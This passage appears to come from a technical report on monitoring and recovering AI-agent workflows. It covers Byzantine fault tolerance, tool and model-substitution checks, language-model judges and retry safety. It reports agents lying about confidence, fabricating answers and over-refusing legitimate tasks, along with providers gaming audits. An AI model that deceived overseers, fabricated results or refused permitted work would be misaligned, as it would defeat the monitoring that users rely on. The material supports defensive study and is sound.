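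Text answers must be compared by meaning, because "Free cancellation until 5 May" and "no charge if you cancel by 5 May" are the same answer in different words. Code can extract the date and the fee and compare those. If a language model compares the texts instead, its mistakes can change the result of the vote. Voting also doesn't work when different answers can both be correct. For example, two sites may sell the same room at different prices. The workflow can still vote on whether the hotel is open on the right dates.

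A workflow also cannot vote on an action by performing it several times. Booking through three sites and accepting the majority reply could leave the traveller with three rooms. In Castro and Liskov's system, all the replicas carry out each operation, but they work on copies of one record, so together they produce one result. With outside services, the workflow can vote on the facts before it books, send one booking to one service, and check the result with the hotel. The vote improves the decision to book but does not stop the chosen service from mishandling the booking.

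### Byzantine fault tolerance for web services

Several research groups adapted Castro and Liskov's algorithm to web services. The algorithm was already fast enough for practical use. In the 2002 tests, a file system with four or seven replicas ran between 2% faster and 24% slower than ordinary versions without replicas.

Merideth, Iyengar and colleagues (2005) describe Thema, which lets ordinary clients call a replicated service and lets that service call services without replicas. *Design and implementation of a Byzantine fault tolerance framework for Web services* (2009) describes BFT-WS and reports a "moderate runtime overhead". BFT-WS is a plug-in for Axis2, a common program for handling SOAP messages, so existing applications need few changes. According to *Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Web Services for n-Tier and Service Oriented Architectures* (Pallemulle and Goldman, 2007), neither system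 lets two replicated services call each other.

Pallemulle and Goldman built Perpetual-WS to fill this gap. Suppose a travel workflow and a hotel service each run on four replicas, so that each side can tolerate one Byzantine replica. A booking then goes through these steps:

1. Each workflow replica sends the request to the hotel's lead replica, which waits for two matching copies.
2. The hotel's replicas agree on the request, and each carries it out on its own copy of the hotel's records.
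3. One hotel replica collects two matching replies and sends them, with proof of who sent them, to the workflow's replicas.
4. The workflow's replicas agree on the reply before any of them uses it.

A single compromised workflow replica cannot make a booking on its own, and the four copies of the request result in one booking.

Perpetual-WS with four replicas on each side handled 31% as many requests per second as a version without replicas when the requests involved almost no work. When each request took 6 milliseconds to process, about as long as a typical database query, the figure rose to 66%. Pallemulle and Goldman also tested a simulated bookshop in which only 5% to 10% of the traffic reached a payment service. Replicating the payment service and the bank behind it, with up to ten replicas each, had little effect on the shop's overall speed. All the machines were on one fast local network,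 so agreement between companies over the internet would probably take longer.

All three systems require the replicated program to be deterministic, so that honest replicas given the same requests produce the same results. Perpetual-WS has the replicas vote on each clock reading or random number so that they all use the same value. A workflow with a model step would need a similar arrangement, because replicas that call the model separately could get different replies.

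The bigger obstacle is that the supplier has to take part. *Towards Trustworthy Coordination for Web Services Business Activities* (Chai, Zhang and colleagues, 2011) uses the example of a travel site that books flights and hotels from third parties. Chai and colleagues replicate only the coordinator, which tells the airline and the hotel whether to keep or undo their bookings. This prevents a faulty coordinator from telling the airline to keep a flight and the hotel to cancel the room, but it does not help if the hotel itself lies. Lamport and colleagues point out that agreement only ensures that every computer uses the same input, which may still be meaningless. If four replicas of a workflow receive a false "booked" from one hotel service, all four will accept it.

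*Towards Fault Tolerance in Web Services Compositions* (2007) describes a method that needs no help from suppliers. The programmer lists alternative services for each operation, and the system calls them, votes on their responses and keeps evaluating each service while the composition runs. This method suits a composed workflow best, because the composer could find the alternatives and write code to convert their answers to a common form. The vote still depends on the alternatives having different sources of error.

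### Services that change after approval

An organisation may test and approve a service but later call a different program, because another tool has copied the approved tool's name and description or the provider has changed the program behind the same address. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, called 59 tools on 16 real MCP servers repeatedly over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses even though the researchers had fixed the software versions. Such changes need not be malicious, but a version number does not guarantee the same behaviour.

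ProbeID identifies a tool by its behaviour. When the organisation approves the tool, ProbeID sends it a set of test requests and stores the responses. Before later use, it picks a secret subset of these requests, sends them to every candidate tool and compares the responses with the stored ones, ignoring fields such as timestamps. It selects the closest candidate, or none if no candidate is close enough or two are almost equally close.

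The number of test requests grows slowly with the number of candidates. Let N be the number of candidates and δ the acceptable probability of a wrong choice. Distances between responses run from 0 to 1, and γ is the least by which a wrong tool's average distance from the stored responses exceeds the right tool's. If the right tool is among the candidates and the test requests are independent, the closest candidate is right with probability at least 1 − δ when the number of requests m satisfies:

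m > (2/γ²) ln(2N/δ)

For γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, ten candidates require 48 requests and 100 candidates require 67. Each candidate must answer every request.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on stored responses from real tools, adding eight impostors with the same description as the real tool. ProbeID chose the right tool in 95.6% of cases, while the better of two programs that compared descriptions did so in about 11%, no better than chance. Checking whether the responses were identical worked as well as ProbeID's distance measure. In another test, an impostor had replaced the real tool, so the method should have refused it. With 32 test requests, the check for identical responses wrongly accepted 0.6% of replacements for eight of the tools. It always accepted the replacements for two others, because none of the stored requests triggered the changed behaviour.

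In the trip workflow, ProbeID could check a tool that converts currency at the rate for a past date. Old responses are a poor reference for a live hotel search because its correct answers change, and nobody should test a payment tool by making payments. ProbeID would also fail to detect a tool that gives the usual answers while sending the traveller's data elsewhere.

### Checking which model is answering

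If the service is a language model, the provider may bill for one model and answer some requests with a cheaper one without disclosing it. Some of the answers may still be right, but any tests the organisation ran on the original model do not apply to the substitute. Settings also vary between honest providers, so a difference in style does not prove substitution.

*API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) describes a test for this that needs only the returned text. The auditor runs a genuine copy of the advertised model and calculates how improbable it finds each token of a response. Let S be the total surprise minus the amount expected from the genuine model, and V the expected variance of that total. The score is:

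z = S/√V

An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the test first finds the temperature at which the scores average about zero. It then counts the responses with z above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more of them than an honest provider's settings would normally produce. An audit of 200 requests costs less than $0.16 in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on a graphics processor.

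Across 26 honest endpoints for two open models, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a substitute answered 10% of the requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The test did worst when the substitute was an earlier version of the advertised model, served by its developer. It never detected this substitute at a 10% share and detected it only 7% of the time at a 25% share. False alarms again accumulate over repeated audits. At a rate of 6.9%, an honest provider audited monthly has about a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the audits are independent.

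The test requires the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. They found that text classifiers distinguished full-precision models from compressed copies with accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing. They suggest secure hardware that can certify which model is running, but this works only if providers adopt it.

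### How a group can "tolerate" 85.7% faulty agents

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to language-model agents that exchange answers. It reports that its method still works when six of seven agents (85.7%) are Byzantine, whereas the classical limit is two of seven. Both results can be correct because they concern different faults and define success differently.

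In the main experiments, the "Byzantine" agents were weaker models trying to answer correctly. One version of the method used one GPT-4o mini agent as the good agent and six GPT-3.5 Turbo agents as the Byzantine ones. Each agent stated its confidence in its answer and adopted a neighbour's answer if the neighbour was more confident. The method then chose the answer with the highest average confidence. On ten school mathematics questions, when every agent could communicate with every other, 70% of the agents' answers were right before any exchange. That is about five of the seven agents on average, so most of the Byzantine agents were giving correct answers. On ten questions about safety, the same version got 20% to 40% right, depending on how the agents were connected.

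The other version got every question right with Llama 3.1 8B as the good agent and six copies of Llama 3 8B as the faulty ones, although only one of the seven agents started with the right answer. Zheng and colleagues calculated each agent's confidence from its model's internal activity, using a classifier trained to recognise correct answers. They did not ask the agents for their confidence, so the faulty ones could not misreport it. A workflow cannot inspect an outside service in this way.

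Success was also easier to achieve than in the classical problem, because a round counted as a success if the group's chosen answer was right. In one network, every round succeeded even though, on average, only two of the seven agents ended with the right answer. Lamport and colleagues require all loyal generals to agree, whatever the traitors do. With six traitors among seven generals, this is trivial because the one loyal general has nobody to agree with. Their limit applies to the worst possible behaviour, while ten questions chosen because the weaker models do badly on them test only one mild kind of fault.

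In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when agents lie about their confidence. They gave dishonest agents wrong answers and a stated confidence of 1.0, the maximum. They compared Zheng and colleagues' method with their own, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), in which each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself. The agent drops up to a set number of the answers that score below its own, then revises its answer using the rest. The table shows how often the majority of the honest agents was right at the end. The ranges cover different network layouts.

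| Test, with seven agents | Dishonest agents | Stated confidence | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 38–49% | 78–79% |
| 30 commonsense questions, GPT-5 and GPT-4o | 1 | 17–27% | 77–83% |
| Competition mathematics, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 10% | 93% |

A single lying agent was enough to defeat the method that had "tolerated" six faulty agents. SAC limited the damage much better, but its effect on the stronger agents was mixed. On MATH-500, another mathematics test, the accuracy of the stronger agents, which used the small model Qwen3-4B, rose from 68% to 71–72%. On the commonsense questions, the accuracy of the GPT-5 agents fell from 83–84% to 78–82%. On the competition problems, each honest copy of GPT-5.6 Sol had answered everything correctly before the exchange, so working alone would have been better. SAC also used 91 model calls per question,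 because each of the seven agents answered once and then made two calls in each of six rounds.

Lee and colleagues tested only one kind of dishonest behaviour, in groups of seven or nine agents without tools. SAC depends on the honest agents recognising a right answer, which a capable model can often do in mathematics by working through the problem. But an agent cannot work out by reasoning whether a hotel has really kept a room, so the workflow has to check with the hotel.

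## Using a language model as the monitor

Most of the checks described so far work only if somebody has decided in advance what to look for. A language model can instead read the request and the trace and judge whether the run is doing what the traveller wanted. How much an organisation can rely on that judgement depends on the job it gives the model.

| Job | Example in the trip workflow |
|---|---|
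| Write the properties | Turn "keep it under 1,500 EUR" into a rule about the total |
| Turn free text into events | Decide whether "fine by me, but ask Anna first" counts as approval |
| Judge each step | Notice that the workflow is booking a flight to San Jose in California when the meeting is in San José, Costa Rica |
| Judge the final answer | Compare the confirmation with the request |
| Explain an alarm | Tell the operator which call went wrong |

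A language model's first job, before the run, is to translate requirements into formal properties. Models translate most plain requirements correctly, but they make enough mistakes that somebody has to check the results. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) proposes using models to draft properties and also to predict how a run is likely to continue, so that a monitor could warn of a violation earlier. Formal methods would still be used to build the monitor and enforce its verdicts, and the monitor would discard predictions that proved unreliable. The paper reports no measurements.

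Turning free text into events is a much narrower task than judging a whole run. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a middle way in which the model extracts a few structured facts and fixed rules make the decision. For example, a model might extract from the approver's message who wrote it, whether they agreed, and any condition they set. A rule then releases the payment only if the right person agreed and no condition is still open. The model can misread the message, but engineers can test the extraction on old messages with known answers. In the ContrAgent tests, correcting the monitor's reading of the most influential event hardly changed the detection rate, so misread events were a minor problem there.

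Researchers have tested the other three jobs more often, with very uneven results.

### Judging the steps or only the answer

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested the same model on both kinds of judging, using a simulated support desk that handles refunds. The test set had 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones of six types. A scripted agent did everything correctly, and a program created each faulty run by making one change, such as paying a refund without first checking that the customer was eligible. The judge was Qwen2.5 14B, a small and now old model. One version of the judge read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, while the other read the whole run and checked each step against the written procedure.

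Four of the six fault types left the reply unchanged. On these, the answer judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type, which looks like partial success. But it flagged the correct versions of the same runs equally often. Mohammadi therefore measures what he calls paired discrimination:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

For the answer judge, Δ was necessarily zero on these faults, because the judge received exactly the same text in both cases. The step judge flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs, so its Δ was 1. When the judge could read every step but was told to assess only the reply, Δ fell to 0.69, so the instructions mattered as well as the access.

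The step judge also caught a fault that none of Mohammadi's eight written rules covered. In 50 runs, the agent looked up the order a second time when it should have read the refund policy, and the judge flagged every case. Mohammadi later wrote a rule that required the exact sequence of calls. It caught all 50 faults, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the original rules had passed, so it was probably too strict. The judge's result is good evidence for the main argument for using a model, which is that it can apply the purpose of a procedure to a case that nobody wrote a rule for.

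The same judge was poor at checking the reply itself. In another 50 runs, the agent added one of four invented promises to an otherwise correct reply. The judge flagged one of these promises every time but the other three only once in 42 runs, although it had the whole trace to compare them with. Taking a majority vote over three answers from the judge made no measurable difference. With a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, the step judge flagged all 100 correct runs.

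A hundred correct runs are also too few to justify blocking anything automatically. A judge that raises no false alarms in 100 correct runs could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs were faulty, only about 55% of the step judge's alarms and 9% of the answer judge's would be right.

Dubey's *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, another older model, as a judge on a wider mix of failures. It detected 54.8% of them and raised false alarms on 5.2% of healthy cases. It caught every case in which the agent drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those in which a tool had returned corrupted content. A judge can recognise drift by comparing the request with what the agent is doing, but it often has nothing to compare corrupted content with. On the same runs, Dubey's learned monitor caught all the corrupted content, though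 it did much worse on some other sets of runs.

Dubey had planned to have the lightweight monitor call the judge only when a run looked suspicious, assuming that a judge would detect 90% of failures with 2% false alarms. With the measured rates, this arrangement recovered 43% of detections instead of 82%, though it still saved as many model calls.

Newer judges are better at separating good runs from bad ones. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges on the goal and steps of recorded runs by web agents. GPT-5.6 with reasoning reached an AUROC of about 0.92 and Claude Opus about 0.93. Several small decision models, which give a verdict without writing out their reasoning, did about as well as GPT-5.6. However, side effects remained hard to detect, with F1 scores between 0.07 and 0.35 for the decision models. A line of code that counts bookings will more reliably detect a side effect such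 as a second hotel booking.

Showing a judge more of the trace does not always improve its judgments. *MCAIR* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini as a judge of whether an agent's final report was faithful to its run. Giving the judge the last part of the run along with the report raised its AUROC slightly for two of the three agents and lowered it for the third. *MCAIR* suggests that tool errors, drafts and irrelevant reasoning distract the judge. The paper's own method, which reads the agent's internal activity, did better, but a caller can use it only on models the caller runs.

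### A judge with and without outside evidence

Without outside evidence, even a careful reader is likely to miss a plausible wrong value. Dip and colleagues tested this in their counting tasks, using gpt-oss-120b as the judge under four conditions. The judge either received the results of SilentGuard's extra queries or did not, and the harness either passed the judge's verdict to the agent as advice or blocked the counts the judge flagged. With no guard, 74.0% of faulty runs ended in a wrong answer.

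| | Verdict is advice | Verdict blocks the count |
|---|---|---|
| Without the extra queries' results | 71.7 | 70.8 |
| With the extra queries' results | 71.2 | 6.1 |

Making the judge's verdict binding achieved almost nothing when the judge did not have the results. When it had them, it flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs and 13.9% of the healthy ones.

Even then, advice hardly reduced the number of wrong answers. In 77.4% of the runs that the judge flagged, the agent reported the flagged count anyway. Blocking cut wrong answers to 6.1% of the runs, mostly because 90.4% ended without a count. The remaining 3.5% ended with the right count.

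The judge did this job less well than code. SilentGuard's own check, which compares the same counts without a model, left 1.7% of answers wrong. On healthy runs, 84.9% of answers were correct with this check, compared with 81.7% under the blocking judge. After the extra queries, the check requires only simple arithmetic. A judge would be more useful where the evidence is text, such as the cancellation terms on two travel sites.

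Dip and colleagues also had each agent run the count check itself and decide what to do about the result. This reduced wrong answers from 74.0% to 56.2% for seven open models and from 70.2% to 4.5% for three GPT-5.6 models. However, the GPT-5.6 models' accuracy on healthy tasks fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they had started refusing to answer almost everything. When SilentGuard made the decision instead, the same models gave wrong answers in 0.5% of faulty runs and were right on 98.1% of healthy tasks. A capable model can therefore run a check and still be a poor choice for deciding how to act on the result.

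### A monitor in four stages

Kaynar and colleagues first built a monitor that only asked a model whether the agent's answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones. The model could not verify the answers, so its vetoes were not much better than guesses.

The second design, the Monitor Agent, leaves most of the decision to code. While the agent works, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks for trouble only after an error has appeared in the trace. Code gives the model a count of identical retries and consecutive errors, and the model may send the agent up to five corrections per run. It might tell the agent to stop repeating a call that was refused for lack of permission, or to look for the same data elsewhere. Once the agent submits its answer, that answer goes through up to four stages.

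| Stage | Carried out by | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Code | Rejects the answer if none of its main values appears in any tool's output |
| Surface | Code | Asks the agent to restate an answer that contains no value to check |
| Recompute | Code | Works out a sum, average or count again from the retrieved rows, and rejects the answer if the result differs |
| Drift | Model | Rejects an answer to a different question |

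The monitor recomputes totals before it can veto an answer as unsupported by the tool outputs, because a correct total may not appear in any single tool's output. The model in the last stage has instructions not to judge the numbers and never to reject an honest report that the data was unavailable. An agent whose answer is rejected gets one chance to revise it, so a mistaken veto does not necessarily ruin a good run.

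The results cover the same tasks and faults as Kaynar and colleagues' earlier figures, in percent of faulted runs.

| Outcome | No monitor | Without the drift stage | All four stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6 | 54.7 | 56.3 |
| Fabricated | 17.3 | 13.4 | 10.8 |
| Reported failure or gave no result | 37.1 | 31.9 | 33.0 |
| Fabricated, partial data only | 38.3 | 40.7 | 32.1 |

Most of the gain in correct answers came without the drift stage. Adding it raised correct answers by another 1.6 percentage points and lowered fabrication by 2.6, so asking a model a narrow question did help. None of the tests isolated the effect of the corrections that Sonnet 4.6 sent during the run. These may account for much of the improvement, because Sonnet 4.6 was stronger than any of the agents it supervised. Correct answers rose from 19% to 39% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 68% to 74% for DeepSeek-V4.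 Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less often, but its correct answers fell by 5.7 points. An organisation that can afford the stronger model as a monitor should also test it as the agent.

The monitor's main weakness, shown in the last row of the table, is partial data. This fault produces no error message, so the monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs that had it. The final stages could not make up for this, because an answer based on half of a hotel service's rooms still uses values from a tool's output and addresses the traveller's question.

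### Why judges flag too much

A judge told to look for anything unusual in a run tends to find something. In the ContrAgent comparison, the judge blocked so much that agents completed only 24% of the permitted tasks. *OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem on a much larger scale, labelling 31,264 runs by agents built on six models. Each run was labelled as normal or as showing one of five kinds of bad process, such as changing data before resolving an ambiguity, or carrying on towards riskier actions after an error. About 9% of the runs that passed their task's final test still showed one of these problems.

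They then compared three detectors on 2,646 labelled runs, 14.8% of which were anomalous. The tuned detector was a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model that they trained on labelled examples. The last column can be calculated from the other figures.

| Detector | Anomalies detected | Alarms that were correct | F1 | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, untuned | 81.3% | 24.1% | 0.372 | about 44% |
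| GPT-5.4 | 81.3% | 28.9% | 0.426 | about 35% |
| Gemma 3 12B, tuned | 81.3% | 66.0% | 0.729 | about 7% |

All three detected the same share of anomalies, so the whole difference comes from false alarms. This doesn't show that the small tuned model is a better judge in general, because it had learned from thousands of labels supplied by another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, what that model counted as an anomaly, while GPT-5.4 had to guess. Liu and colleagues also had two people label 300 of the runs. Measured against these human labels, adding a written guide to the five categories raised GPT-5.4's F1 from 0.286 to 0.557 and MiniMax-M3's from 0.303 to 0.704.

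An organisation can copy this cheaply by writing down what counts as a fault, with borderline examples, before it pays for any training. Mohammadi's step judge had the procedure and the list of fault types in its prompt, which probably helps explain why it raised no false alarms. The human labels are uncertain too. Only 25 of the 300 runs were anomalous, and the two annotators disagreed about 22 runs in total.

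A weak monitor can also have high accuracy. *AutoRAS* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that designs teams of agents and uses a model to look for nine kinds of failure in their runs. People labelled 100 runs for all nine, giving 900 yes-or-no judgements. GPT-4o mini agreed with 94.9% of them, GPT-5.4 with 96.4% and Gemini 3 Pro with 96.6%. These figures mean little unless we know how often the right answer was "yes". In another test, Yue and colleagues used a random monitor that reported each failure with 11% probability. If real failures were about that common, a monitor that always answered "no" would be right 89% of the time, and GPT-5.4 would have avoided about two-thirds of its mistakes. If only 4% of the labels were "yes", always answering "no" would be right 96% of the time, and the models would have added almost nothing.

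Replacing the real monitor with the random one reduced AutoRAS's accuracy by only about two percentage points on each of two benchmarks. AutoRAS combines the monitor's reports over many runs, so a single mistake matters less than it would for a gate that must decide on one payment. Some of the nine labels also hardly require a model. For example, code can check whether a run lacks a verification step or whether an agent repeats the same answer more than three times.

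In *MAADBENCH*, Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) found much weaker judges. Their agents solved escape-room puzzles made of small tasks with known answers, so a program could label every action as right or wrong. Ma and colleagues compared 25 detectors on 17,180 actions, about a fifth of them wrong. Versions of Gemma 4 given no examples had AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.60, not far above chance. XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, reached 0.88 after training on labelled actions.

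The comparison favours XGBoost, which learned from thousands of actions in the same puzzles, and results from open models of this kind are weak evidence of what the strongest judges could do. Still, it suggests training a detector that needs little compute for any workflow that runs often and has a reliable record of past failures. The hardest mistakes for all the methods to detect were bad choices about which puzzle to attempt next, whose effects appear only later. Detectors also missed the first error in a chain more often than the errors that followed from it.

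### Judging a run before it ends

*AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses an auditor to check a run while it is in progress, which is harder than judging a finished run because the auditor must decide without seeing later steps. After every step, the auditor reads the run so far and either lets it continue or raises an alarm, naming the step and the agent at fault. It looks for the decisive error, defined as the earliest step whose correction could have turned the failure into a success.

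Applying that definition sometimes requires information that the trace doesn't contain. Suppose the trip goes over budget because the flight costs 900 EUR and the only available hotel costs 700 EUR. Booking the flight could be the decisive step, since a cheaper flight would have left enough money for the hotel. But the workflow books the flight before anyone has looked up hotel prices, so an auditor has no reason to object at that point.

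Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, for this task. Their collection, AFTraj-2K, has about 2,300 runs. To produce some of the failures, they inserted an error into a successful run and let the agents continue. For natural failures, several model judges had to agree on the decisive step. They first trained the model on pairs of partial runs that differed by a single turn, one ending just before the error and the other just after it. An earlier attempt without this stage produced an auditor that labelled everything safe.

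The finished auditor had an Exact-F1 score of 66.44 out of 100. Zhang and colleagues report that this is up to 19.9% better than the strongest commercial model they tested, from a group that included GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The auditor's estimate of where the error occurred was also about three times closer. As with OpenClawBench, part of this lead comes from training on the same kind of labels as those used in the test.

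False alarms also build up over the steps of a run. If a judge flags 2% of healthy steps and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 15% chance of flagging a healthy eight-step run at least once. The real figure is probably lower, because a judge that wrongly flags one step may wrongly flag the next for the same reason. Operators should still measure the false-alarm rate per run, not per step.

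The monitor's last job is to explain an alarm, which also depends mainly on naming the faulty step. Mohammadi's step judge named the right step for 84% of the faults it detected, in runs of about six steps. This is much harder in longer runs. Shah and Kathrotia cite results from Who&When, a collection of failed runs by groups of agents, in which the best of three early methods identified the responsible step only 14.2% of the time. Mohammadi also notes that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it decided, so a plausible explanation may not be the real reason for the verdict. An operator can still use the explanation to decide where to look first. A mistake then wastes a few minutes, which is less harmful than a wrong veto that stops a trip.

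### When the composer and the monitor make the same mistake

If the composer misreads a request, for example by taking the 1,500 EUR budget as a limit on each booking, a monitor that misreads it the same way will approve the result. If each misreads 5% of requests, both misread 0.25% of requests when their mistakes are independent, but as many as 5% when the same sentences mislead them both.

None of these studies measured how often a composer and a monitor misread the same request, so the true figure could lie anywhere in this range. The closest evidence is indirect. Mohammadi cites earlier work showing that model judges prefer their own output. Dip and colleagues had the agent's own model review each call before it ran, and 73.8% of answers were wrong, compared with 74.0% without the review. This does not show that the agent and the reviewer shared an error, because a different model would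 also have had no evidence of the service's fault.

It therefore makes sense to use a model from another developer as the monitor. The monitor should also write down what the request requires before it reads the composer's plan, as with tests written before the code. Neither step helps if the request is ambiguous. In that case, disagreement between the two models is more useful than agreement, because it gives the harness a reason to ask the traveller.

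### What a verdict costs

The studies report costs in different units, but the gaps between the methods are large enough to compare.

| Monitor | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Dubey's learned monitor | Under 1 millisecond per step |
| SilentGuard's code checks | 18.9 seconds per faulty run, with no extra model call |
| The judge in the same tests | 47.2 seconds per faulty run |
| Kaynar and colleagues' Monitor Agent | 6.4 model calls per run on average, for an agent that takes 11 steps |
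| AutoRAS's monitor, reading finished runs | About $0.003 per run with GPT-4o mini, $0.05 with GPT-5.4 |

SilentGuard was faster than the judge but used more tokens. Ma and colleagues put the difference between model judges and conventional detectors at about a factor of 100.

Reading a run after every step costs more than reading it once, because the judge rereads the earlier events each time. For a run of n events of similar length, it reads n(n + 1)/2 events in total. That is 36 events for the eight-event trip, or 4.5 times as many as in a single reading, and about 50 times as many for a run of 100 events. Providers often charge less for text that a model has read recently, which reduces the difference in cost but doesn't remove it.

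For the trip workflow, the five cents a judge costs is trivial next to a 1,500 EUR booking, and even a judge at every step would cost well under a dollar. The delay is also tolerable before a payment. Cost matters much more for a workflow that converts a currency or looks up an address thousands of times an hour, where the judge could easily cost more than the work. In both cases, false alarms may cost more than running the judge, because people have to review them. If 2% of runs fail, only about 18% of the judge's alarms would be correct at the rates Dubey measured.

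### Code first, then the model

The results support using code for every check that code can do. In the trip workflow, code can check that approval came before payment, that the bookings total no more than 1,500 EUR, that the dates in the reply match the request, and that the hotel service's counts add up. These checks take almost no compute, and a failed check gives the harness a specific reason to stop.

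A model can then handle what remains, which includes turning the approver's message into fields for a rule, comparing cancellation terms written in different words, and checking whether this is the trip the traveller wanted. Its prompt should define what counts as a fault and include the trace, since the judges that read only the final answer did worst. The harness should extract the budget and dates from the request before any service replies, so that no reply can change them. The monitor should treat every reply as untrusted data and never as instructions, because a service can include text that misleads the model.

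The effect of the model's verdict should depend on the evidence behind it. Suppose a traveller requests a trip to Costa Rica, and the model objects that the workflow is about to book a flight to California. The model can cite "Costa Rica" in the request and the airport code in the pending call. Code can then look up the airport's country, confirm the mismatch and block the payment. If the model reports only that the hotel's price seems suspicious, code has nothing to confirm yet. The harness can look for evidence by asking a second service or the traveller, and let the booking go ahead if the price turns out to be right.

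An organisation may still want to block some calls based only on the verdict of a language-model judge, when no other check exists and a mistake would have serious consequences. It should first run the judge on its own workflow without letting it block anything. About 300 fault-free runs without a false alarm would show that the false-alarm rate is probably below 1%. The organisation also needs runs with deliberately inserted faults, each paired with its fault-free original, because a judge that never raises an alarm would pass the first test.

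## Recovering without making things worse

The wrong response to an alarm can do more harm than the original fault. For example, if a payment to an airline times out, sending it again may buy a second ticket. The right response depends mainly on whether the fault is temporary, whether anyone knows if the call took effect, and whether its effect can be undone.

| Response | When it suits | How it can make things worse |
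|---|---|---|
| Retry the call | The fault will pass, and the first call had no effect or is safe to repeat | The traveller pays twice |
| Switch to another service | The fault will last, and the first call had no effect | Both services book a room |
| Compensate | The call took effect, and the service offers a way to undo it | The workflow refunds a payment that never happened |
| Roll back and re-run | A model reasoned badly, and the repeated steps change nothing outside the workflow | The re-run repeats a booking |
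| Replan | The original plan can no longer work, but another can | The new plan leaves out a requirement, such as approval |
| Abstain | No reliable answer is available, and nothing is half finished | The traveller has a flight and no hotel |
| Call a person | The outcome stays unknown, or a mistake would be serious | The answer comes after the fare has expired |

An error message often shows whether the workflow should retry. If the airline's service replies that it is busy and did not process the request, the workflow can safely retry a minute later. If the service rejects a field name, retrying the same request will not help. Abstaining works well for searches, as when SilentGuard's agents reported that they could not determine a count, but it is a poor response halfway through a purchase.

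### A timeout on the flight payment

Suppose the trip workflow sends a 900 EUR payment for the flight and gets no reply. The table shows what happens after each of three quick responses.

| Response | If the payment went through | If it never arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Pay again | Two tickets, for 1,800 EUR | One ticket |
| Assume success | One ticket | A confirmation but no ticket |
| Refund at once | No ticket, and the money back | A refund of money that nobody paid |

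None of these is safe in both cases. Trofimov and Novikov count the blind refund as an error even if the payment went through, because the workflow acted without evidence. They accept a refund operation that first looks up the payment and returns the money only if it finds one. Abandoning the trip is no safer, since the airline may be keeping the 900 EUR. The machines in a distributed database run a protocol that eventually settles a doubtful transaction, but an airline runs no such protocol with its customers, so the outcome stays unknown until the airline provides a way to find out.

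An agent that does a task well under normal conditions may still handle a timeout badly. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 workflows in pairs, once normally and once with the reply to a successful change removed. The agents used two small, old Llama models. They completed 83.5% of the normal runs, but they also completed the paired run with the lost reply in only 46.7% of those cases. When the harness retried after every error, 53.3% of the faulted runs produced a duplicate effect.

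### Checking before retrying

The obvious remedy is to ask the service what happened. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe a wrapper around tool calls that does this. After a timeout it waits, then checks whether the intended effect exists:

- If the effect exists, the wrapper reports success.
- If the effect does not exist, the wrapper sends the call again.
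- If the check is inconclusive, the wrapper waits and checks again, up to a set limit.

The check has to cover the whole effect of the request, because a booking record may exist without a ticket. It also requires a read operation that returns up-to-date data and lets the caller recognise its own request.

Even a perfect read operation fails if the payment is still on its way. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves this by comparing two cases. The payment times out at time t₀. In one case it never takes effect, and in the other it takes effect at t₀ + δ. If new payments take a time λ to appear in the airline's records, every query before t₀ + δ + λ gets the same answer in both cases. A workflow that always completes the purchase within a time T in the first case must resend the payment by t₀ + T. It will therefore also resend in the second case, and pay twice, whenever:

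δ > T + λ

If the airline guarantees that no request takes longer than Δ, the workflow can wait until t₀ + Δ + λ, check, and then resend safely, but few services publish such a limit.

Li measured the effect with simulated services and models available in September 2026. The table gives the share of runs that contained a duplicate for the six strongest models. These models had instructions to do everything exactly once.

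| Fault | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The service acted, but its reply was lost | 0.5% |
| The request was still on its way | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

The strongest models have therefore learned to check before retrying, but checking only helps when a reply is lost. When the network delivers a request twice, the call appears to succeed, so the model has no reason to check.

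Waiting works if the delay has a short, known limit. When requests always took effect after 90 seconds, a harness that waited 120 seconds before checking achieved exactly the intended effects in 99% of runs. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, even a one-hour wait succeeded in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes.

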